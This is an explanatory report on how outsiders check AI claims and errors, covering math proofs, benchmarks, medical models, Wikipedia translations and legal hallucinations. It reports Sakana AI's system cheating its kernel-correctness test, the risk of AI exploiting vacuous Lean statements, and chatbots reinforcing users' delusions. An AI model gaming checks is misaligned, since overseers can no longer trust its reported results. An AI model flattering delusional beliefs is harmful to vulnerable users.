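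Reading this carefully takes a lot of time. Thirty people worked for two days, which is about a day and a half of one person's work per answer, even though no answer could be longer than 12 pages. Lauren Williams, another organiser, calls the job "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Volunteers will check a famous result, but they are unlikely to check every proof a model can write.

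### Astra's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, then its next major model. They included an upper limit on how tightly balls can be packed in high-dimensional spaces and a disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The announcement originally described the problems as ones that "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", a phrase Willison (2026) quoted that day.

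Specialists went through the nearly 250 pages in the following days, and by 7 August some had complained publicly about two of the most exciting results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof about packing balls depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own, but that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research, and that the failure to credit earlier work seemed "completely systematic".

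The other complaint concerned sofic groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Nobody had found a non-sofic group in more than 25 years until Astra constructed one. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he and his colleagues read the proof closely and saw that its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Those papers were evidence that the subject had not gone a decade without progress.

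In this case the publicity seems to have been at fault, not the paper. Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work, and he blamed a "big PR machine". The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest says that the manuscript explicitly names both earlier results as its main inputs. The institute employs Gábor Kun, who wrote one of the two earlier papers and co-wrote the other, so it would have had good reason to complain if his name had been missing.

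OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI stressed correctness, but Miller and Fournier-Facio had not complained about that. The company promised small updates to the paper that week. It also removed the claim about a decade without progress from the announcement, which now says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

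The person best placed to notice missing credit is usually the one whose idea it was. Schwartz and Miller could recognise their own arguments immediately and had a strong motive to object. If an idea's originator has died, has left mathematics or never reads the new paper, the omission could easily go unnoticed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on OpenAI's ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. They organised the reviewing and wrote some of the reports, so they aren't independent judges, and the reports vary in depth. One reviewer wanted major revisions to the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem about convex shapes, because several steps were too compressed to check. Another objection, to a result in quantum computing, was mistaken because software that extracted text from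 the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

### Sakana AI's faster programs

In fields other than mathematics, a claim can be much quicker to check if outsiders can run the product. On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced a system that used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. The company said the new kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

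Programmers on X tried the published kernels. One found that a kernel with a supposed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. Others looked at Sakana's testing code, which compared each kernel's output with the correct answer. Some kernels seemed to pass without doing the calculation, because the correct answer was still in the computer's memory from an earlier run. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its speed test twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company suspicious.

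On 21 February Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat the test, apologised, and promised to revise its paper. The episode lasted about a day because anyone with a suitable graphics chip could repeat the measurement in minutes.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Sakana's system found a flaw in the automatic test used to check its work. Mathematicians have a far more reliable automatic test in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel (unrelated to Sakana's kernels) is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already accepted. Anyone who trusts the kernel can be confident of a proof without reading it. OpenAI published Lean versions of all ten Astra results, so a gap in the written explanation of one of them doesn't necessarily put the theorem in doubt.

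Lean can also catch errors that human readers have missed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes translating into Lean a published theorem behind a landmark result in quantum computing. The printed theorem required a quantity k to be at least the product of two other quantities, m and d, but a later step in the proof needs k to be at least 400 times that product. With that condition corrected and some other repairs, the conclusion still holds.

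But Lean's kernel checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a company wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, but its formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers that are both above 2 and below 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A contradictory assumption placed before a theorem has a similar effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for Lean users, warned that AI systems could exploit such quirks to make a proof look believable, though he added that this had been rare so far.

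One remedy is to have someone else write the theorem statement first. A tool called Comparator then checks a file containing the proof against a "challenge" file containing the theorem. According to the tool's page on Lean's package site, if the check succeeds, the proof establishes exactly the theorem in the challenge, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list and passes the kernel's checks. This assumes that the kernel has no bugs and that the proof file can't break out of the protected environment in which it runs.

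People still have to make sure that the challenge file matches what they mean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom selected, with the statements already written in Lean. His judgement matters because Erdős sometimes worded problems ambiguously, and someone has to decide which version is sensible.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement in Lean, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement the company advertises. Lean checks only the first. Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of all ten solutions in Weil's post even though the post was false.

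Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for a proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can "blow up", or predict infinite speeds. Lean had certified the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result for a simpler set of equations the night before. He had worked on it with Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method.

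Bubeck agreed that the methods were similar but denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company also said that Buckmaster's recent prompts to Codex, its coding assistant, could not have influenced the model. Both sides' methods derive from earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Outsiders can compare the published proofs with that work, but they can't see OpenAI's logs and training data, where any evidence about Buckmaster's allegation would be.

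### Proofs that nobody could have found

Specialists can check many proofs that they could not have found themselves. If a proof is too long or strange for anyone to follow, they can start with the theorem's statement, which is usually far shorter. They need to read the statement even if Lean has accepted the proof.

Specialists can also test parts of the result. One reviewer of Astra's work on packing balls independently calculated the theorem's central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, without redoing the full analysis. A different value would have exposed a serious problem, while the agreement is useful but weaker evidence, because an error elsewhere could leave the constant unchanged.

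Later research can provide a stronger check. Another of Astra's results concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a regular grid nearest to a given target. Astra proved that in n dimensions it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. A mathematician named Song has since proved the same for much larger factors, up to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers define the problem the same way, Song's theorem implies Astra's, so Astra's result no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone.

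Mathematicians can sometimes turn a strange proof into one that others can follow. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version. Within weeks, others had improved on the result. But the pool of independent readers can shrink. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia to work at OpenAI.

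AI could also help with questions of novelty and credit. GPT-5 found ten solutions that Bloom had missed, so a company could use a model to look for earlier versions of a result before announcing it. This can't yet replace a specialist in the field. The harnesses in First Proof's second batch tried to check their own citations, but the referees still found many mistakes.

Specialists may not have time to check all the AI-written mathematics they are able to check. Bloom says that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. In November 2025, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, would reply to an amateur's argument on Bloom's website the same day. He has since stepped away from that community to do his own work.

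## How often are the outsiders' reports right?

Companies rarely publish how many outside reports they receive or confirm, so for most AI products outsiders can't calculate what share of the reports are correct. The curl project is an exception, but its figures, about 5% and later 15–16%, count only reports of genuine vulnerabilities, not ordinary bugs.

For AI models, the best evidence comes from a few disputes in which somebody went back and checked what the critics had said.

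### The exam with disputed answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that developers use to compare their models. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in 2025, with questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, explains how they chose the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes and sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed to answer it. People made over 70,000 attempts to write such a question, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

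In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

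One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that it is missing from published tables of the Earth's noble gases.

The organisers accepted only questions that models failed, which probably let in many with wrong official answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 90% of the other 950. That leaves 95 sound questions. All 50 faulty ones also remain if no model happens to give the same wrong answer, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%. These numbers are invented, but *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, shows the same tendency.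 When experts reviewed 40 of its questions after testing, they wanted to change or remove 16 of the 20 hardest and only five of the other 20.

The exam's makers responded with their own review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule, although the two reviews did not cover exactly the same questions. The makers also invited the public to report errors and checked the reports by hand, but did not say how many they received or upheld.

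An experiment with another benchmark suggests that one expert's dissent is not enough to show that an official answer is wrong. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions without seeing the papers behind them. On average they chose the official answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94% of the questions. Of the chemists' 4,800 answers, about 1,280 differed from the official one. At most 288 of these were on the 36 questions where fewer than five chemists chose the official answer. So more than three quarters of the disagreements were on questions where most of the chemists chose the official answer.

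The chemists answered the questions unaided, and a reviewer who can read the official explanation and look things up should do better. The comparison still shows why the rate at which experts disagree with an exam is a poor substitute for the exam's error rate. An expert's objection might reveal a mistake in the exam or a gap in the expert's knowledge, and readers can't distinguish the two from the percentage alone.

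### Later audits of the same exam

Two later groups found even more problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Not all of the 1,143 official answers were false, because some of these questions needed a correction only to the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. When the question or answer had changed, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the new version. Over the whole exam, they gained 7 to 10 points.

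The expert reviewers could decide whether an answer was valid more often in mathematics than in physics, engineering or the humanities. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they judged 59.6% of the answers valid and 36.8% invalid, leaving few undecided. In the other three fields, they could not decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers.

Physicists at Yale have since checked 98 of the exam's physics questions, giving each to someone who worked in its subfield (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). According to the official marking, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at these questions. The question or official answer was defective in 86 cases, and in another four the automatic marker had rejected a correct answer. The model was wrong in the remaining eight.

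| Reviewers | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement (one dissenter is not enough) | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Same | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Needed revision, including to the explanation | 46% |
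| Ansari and colleagues | Text-only physics | Wrong answer, ambiguity or missing assumption | At least 43% |

The physics figure is a minimum because the Yale group did not check questions that the model had answered "correctly" at least once. Some of those may also have wrong official answers that the model happened to match. This choice also helped the model's score, which rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the group dropped the 86 defective questions. Removing questions that a model has failed raises its score, whether or not the remaining questions are sound.

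But the group also checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, not just those the model had failed. It found that 29 questions needed repairs and one could not be repaired. The model's score still rose, from 61% to 87.2%.

Automatic marking can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form. On another test, the official answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. The model wrote P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, and got no credit. Anyone who reports a model's mistake because its answer differs from an official one could be making the same error.

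Humanity's Last Exam is still changing, and its makers plan a version called HLE-Rolling that they will keep updating. They have reason to, because a large share of these outside audits of the exam held up under later review.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Many ChatGPT users already suspected that it had become worse when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it in July 2023. The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version at determining whether a number was prime.

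Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers had misunderstood the result. They distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gains most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Later adjustments can change how the model responds to a given prompt without removing the capability.

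They also found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers in it were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). On such a test, a model that always says "prime" scores 100% and one that always says "composite" scores zero, even if neither can recognise a prime number. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared.

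The paper's abstract now reports a test on both primes and composites, in which GPT-4's score fell from 84% to 51%. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of the two, so the March version did better than guessing and the June version barely did. This weakens the objection that the whole decline came from the choice of numbers. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That is a change in behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later repeated their view that there was no evidence the model had lost the capability and that slightly different prompts could bring it out.

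Reports that GPT-4 had changed were correct, but the claim that it had lost an ability lacked evidence. People who relied on the old prompts had a real complaint either way. GPT-3.5 did much better on the prime-number task in June than in March, and Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

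OpenAI replaced both models long ago, but the same confusion can occur with any update. Users who noticed a real decline in Claude were also wrong about the cause.

### PubPeer

PubPeer, a website founded in 2012, lets readers publicly criticise published scientific papers, anonymously if they wish. Its moderators try to keep out comments that nobody can check. The site asks commenters for specific claims with analysis, support and context, and discourages adjectives such as "fatal" and "devastating". These rules can make comments more precise and polite, but a comment that follows them can still be false.

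Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) classified 17,244 papers that had received comments on the website PubPeer. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the comments on 82.9% of the papers pointed to fraud, manipulation, faulty methods or honest mistakes. Journals had issued a correction, retraction or other notice for only 21.5% of the papers that the researchers thought deserved one.

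PubPeer's precision is probably higher than 21.5%, but nobody knows by how much. A correction is good evidence that a critic was right, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the critic was wrong, because the journal may not have investigated or may not have finished. The 82.9% figure, however, doesn't measure how many papers were faulty, because the researchers based their classification on what the comments alleged.

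An earlier analysis of PubPeer comments, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found a smaller share of serious criticism. Of 177 comments on research articles, 4% concerned misconduct, 3% identified errors, 16% raised questions about methods, and a third contained little more than a link. This analysis counted comments, whereas Ortega and Delgado-Quirós counted papers, and one serious comment is enough to put a paper in their 82.9%.

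The journals' editors had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern, which are warnings that a paper may be unreliable, without knowing about the PubPeer comments on their articles. Treating every correction as the result of a comment would therefore overstate PubPeer's effect.

### Community Notes

The social network X uses a stricter filter. Under its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

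X has published the calculation behind this rule. In its basic form, the software tries to predict the rating that user u gives to note n:

rating = μ + gᵤ + hₙ + vᵤ × sₙ.

Here μ is a constant, gᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, vᵤ is the user's viewpoint, sₙ is the note's slant, and hₙ is the helpfulness that viewpoint cannot explain. The software estimates all of these from past ratings, so users don't have to state their politics. In the basic model, a note needs an hₙ of about 0.4 to appear.

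In a simplified case, μ is 0.3, users are equally generous, and two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A hundred people in the first group rate a note 1, for helpful, and 20 in the second rate it 0, so its average is 0.83. The formula fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. A second note averages 0.8 in both groups. It has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.5, so X shows it despite its lower average.

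Published notes seem to be accurate on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues judged about 97% of a sample of 205 notes on the vaccines to be accurate. That subject has plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may be lower for others.

The filter achieves this precision but leaves out most notes and delays the rest. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes submitted on X never reached the public. Published notes took 14 days on average to appear, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Many of the hidden notes were probably correct but had too few ratings, or too few from one side.

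A similar rule could help an AI company with complaints about political bias. It would help less with a mistranslated Welsh sentence, because the people able to judge the translation may all have similar politics, and a politically mixed group may not know enough Welsh to judge it.

### What makes a report believable

Four signs can help a company judge whether a report is right, though each can also mislead: the report includes an example the company can reproduce, it gives the exact version of the model, other people have repeated the finding, and the reporter has been right before.

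An example lets an engineer see the fault instead of relying on the reporter's description, but even a real example may be unrepresentative. The 500 prime numbers in the ChatGPT dispute were real examples, and anyone could repeat the test, but they could not show whether the model recognised primes. A person can also try a hundred prompts and post only the one bad answer. A full record of the conversation is much better evidence than a screenshot, which may leave out an earlier message that told the chatbot to answer that way.

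The version matters because a name such as "GPT-4" can cover several models. Chen and colleagues could measure a change only because they knew which answers came from March and which from June. Even an exact version number does not guarantee identical conditions, because requests can be misrouted, as some to Claude Sonnet 4 were. The reporter should also record the date, the settings and the product they used to reach the model.

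Several reports of the same error are strong evidence if the reporters work separately. If each of three reporters has a 30% chance of being mistaken, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are mistaken is 2.7%. If two of them repeat what the first one wrote, that chance is still 30%. Two experts who independently propose the same correction are less likely to be mistaken than two who only object, because mistaken experts often disagree with each other. In the *ChemExplain* experiment, two or three chemists missed the official answer on 414 questions, and on 77.5% of those questions they chose different wrong answers.

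Organised campaigns exploit the habit of judging a complaint by how many accounts post it. Fans of a withdrawn model, or people with a stake in a rival, could get hundreds of accounts to post the same complaint about the model's replacement. The Community Notes rule gives some protection, since a hundred like-minded raters could not get the note in the example published. But a patient group could get around the rule by first rating unrelated notes as its opponents would, until the software assigned some of the group's accounts the opposite viewpoint. A campaign can also be about a real fault, so a company that dismisses complaints because they look coordinated may reject a correct report. Counting the separate examples of a fault is safer than counting the accounts that report it.

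A reporter's good track record saves time, but it applies mainly to the subject in which they earned it. One of the *ChemExplain* chemists scored 94.1% on questions in his own specialty, while the eight chemists averaged 73.3% across all of chemistry. Someone can also build a record with easy reports before sending a false one. And a company that trusts only proven reporters may shut out newcomers, as GitHub may with its invitation-only bounty tier.

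## Which errors does nobody outside check?

Nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed, so the best evidence comes from faults that outsiders noticed late or by accident. This evidence probably makes outsiders look better at finding errors than they are, since somebody did eventually notice each fault.

| Why outsiders were silent | Case | Time until it was widely known |
|---|---|---|
| Few qualified people looked closely | An imaginary brain structure in a Google paper | About 15 months |
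| Few speakers of the language edited the site | Fake Scots on Wikipedia | About seven years |
| Outsiders could not see the system | Epic's sepsis warnings in hospitals | At least two and a half years |
| The harm built up slowly | Chatbots that reinforce delusions | About two and a half years |

The table omits wrong answers to private questions and errors in hazardous subjects because they rarely become public. It also omits proofs too difficult for any expert to follow and Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers, which took a median of more than three and a half years to correct.

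### A part of the brain that doesn't exist

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a group of AI models for medicine, with a research paper and a blog post. As an example of what the models could do, the paper described a brain scan in which Med-Gemini had found an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", damage that radiologists had missed. The brain has no basilar ganglia, and The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) explains that the phrase mixes up the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. Doctors typically treat problems in the two very differently.

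The paper's more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication all missed the error. Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also does research on AI, spotted it and told Google on LinkedIn and in messages to the authors. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without telling readers. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original word and added a caption describing it as a common mis-transcription that Med-Gemini had learned from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article.

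Accounts differ on how long the error went unnoticed. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* says it went uncaught for over a year. The Verge says Moore looked at the paper "early on", when its authors were promoting it, but gives no date. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the paper to 6 May 2024, and OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025) dates the public reports to 4 August 2025. If The Verge is right, the error may have been noticed quickly, and most of the 15 months between those dates was a delay in correcting it.

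Any neurologist or radiologist could have recognised this error, but few of them study the examples in a paper about AI. Those who do may read "basilar" as "basal" without noticing. If Google's explanation is correct, the doctors whose reports went into the training data made the same mistake, and their colleagues did not correct it.

A doctor who knows the anatomy would probably work out what the model meant, so this error was more embarrassing than dangerous. But it appeared in an example that Google had chosen to impress doctors, and most of a medical model's output never gets that many expert readers.

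### Languages with few editors

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Scots edition of Wikipedia was not in Scots. An American teenager who didn't speak the language had written more than 20,000 of its articles, largely by replacing words in English sentences with the help of an online dictionary. He had started in 2013, when he was 12, and seems to have meant well.

About 1.5 million people in Scotland told the 2011 census that they could speak Scots. But nearly all of them also read English, and English Wikipedia is much larger, so they had little reason to open the Scots edition, which still has only three administrators.

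Other languages have far fewer speakers. One article in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia gave Canada's population as 41. When Kenneth Wehr took over that edition, he began by deleting nearly all of its articles.

AI has made such pages much quicker to produce. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. These figures count machine translations rather than errors. Some of the translations may be adequate, but nobody can tell how many without editors who know the language.

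Where Wikipedia has enough editors, they can catch bad translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. The editors had found swapped sources, new sentences with no source and paragraphs based on unrelated material. To find such errors, somebody has to read both the translation and its sources.

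A few users can also take control of a small edition. Shi and colleagues cite research on editions where this happened and misinformation persisted. An outsider who corrects a page there may find that the people who wrote the error also decide whether the correction stays.

Language models learn partly from Wikipedia, and some languages have little other text online. A model that learns from bad translations will write the language badly, and people may then use it to produce more articles. The developer is unlikely to hear about the mistakes from users. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one viewer in 100,000 reports a given mistake. Even if all of Greenland's roughly 57,000 inhabitants saw it, the chance of at least one report would be 43%.

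### Systems that outsiders can't see

The public can't check a model that runs inside a hospital, a firm or a government agency. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software sees only that refusal and can't compare it with the bank's other decisions.

The best-known example is a program from Epic, which makes medical records software. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

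At the threshold the researchers used, the program would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, so about 12% of the alerts were right, and the program missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the program gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the program to the hospital, as it says customers should before using it. Tuning might have improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but changing the threshold has no effect on the 63%.

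Bedside nurses and doctors were badly placed to discover this. They saw false alarms, which are common with hospital equipment, but when the program missed a case, they saw no alert to question. The Michigan researchers could measure its accuracy because they had the scores and outcomes for thousands of hospital stays. Their records began in December 2018 and their results appeared in June 2021, so the program had been in use for at least two and a half years before the public learned of the problem.

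Official reporting systems don't fill this gap. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, and another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. A hospital also has to suspect the device before it sends a report, and a missed diagnosis can easily look like bad luck or a doctor's mistake.

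An error inside a hospital can spread without anyone outside seeing it. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the US hospital group Providence, told The Verge about a note in which someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer test as negative. An AI tool read the note and repeated the mistake.

Sometimes the public can see a system's output but not the process that is supposed to correct it. Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopaedia, has over 6 million articles and a form for suggesting changes, which the AI is meant to review. Lawfare reports that the site appears to have stopped handling suggestions and updating its articles on 24 April 2026, without announcing it. Lawfare described the halt more than three months later. A reader whose suggestion went unanswered could have assumed the queue was long.

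### Readers who can't judge the answer

People ask chatbots whether a rash is serious, whether they can end a lease early, or how to declare income from a second job. They might not show the answer to anyone who could spot a mistake, because these matters are private.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest by an AI model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate. The participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. They had no personal stake in the questions, though, and someone who is ill might check more carefully or be more eager to believe good news.

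Users could compensate for their lack of knowledge by checking the sources, but most don't. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The true share may be lower, since people tend to exaggerate how carefully they check things. Some see no need to check. In a 2025 BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35.

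Some users discover the mistake later. Someone who follows bad tax advice in March may get a letter from the tax office the next year. By then they may have deleted the conversation, or blame themselves for misunderstanding the rules. A doctor or lawyer who deals with the consequences is better able to recognise the error, but hears only the patient's or client's account of what the chatbot wrote.

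### Harm that builds slowly

Some conversations cause harm over weeks, even though each answer looks acceptable by itself. It isn't unusual for a chatbot to tell a lonely person that their theory is interesting, but if it agrees every day for two months while the theory grows into a belief that secret agents are following them, it may help make that person ill.

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was speculating and had no confirmed cases. The subject became widely known only in spring 2025, through the Reddit posts and magazine stories about "spiritual delusions" mentioned earlier.

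OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October it estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because people who are already ill also use chatbots. Outsiders could not have made this estimate without the company's records, and even a very large number of cases can be hard to see when they are spread across the world.

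The people around each user had only part of the evidence. The user was unlikely to complain, because someone with a delusion doesn't regard it as an error. Relatives saw the person change but often hadn't read the conversations. A psychiatrist might see one such patient in a year and reasonably attribute the illness to something else. Østergaard's warning could have prompted a search for cases, but that would have required following the same users for months, which companies were much better placed to do than psychiatrists.

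### Errors too dangerous to publish

If a chatbot gives an almost correct method for making a nerve agent, a chemist who publicly corrects it completes the recipe. Specialists therefore can't share and compare examples of such errors on social media the way users did with Twitter's cropping software. Many of them also work under secrecy rules. Coordinated disclosure helps less here than with software. Developers can usually publish a vulnerability's details once people have installed the fix, but a poison recipe remains dangerous after the company has fixed its model. Outsiders can report these errors privately, but the public will seldom learn how long they lasted.

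### Why opposing lawyers check citations

In court, by contrast, the other side can gain from finding a mistake. In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and told the court two weeks later that they couldn't find them. The judge later sanctioned the two lawyers responsible for the brief (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

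Finding an invented case can discredit an opponent's argument and bring in money. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations. Anyone with access to a good legal database can also easily check whether a case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these incidents. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that 1,116 of the 1,600 cases he had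 collected by June came from the United States. This is partly because American court records are easier to get.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. The database therefore omits fabrications that nobody spotted and those that lawyers withdrew before the judge commented on them.

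The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet, so the real decline may be smaller. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts.

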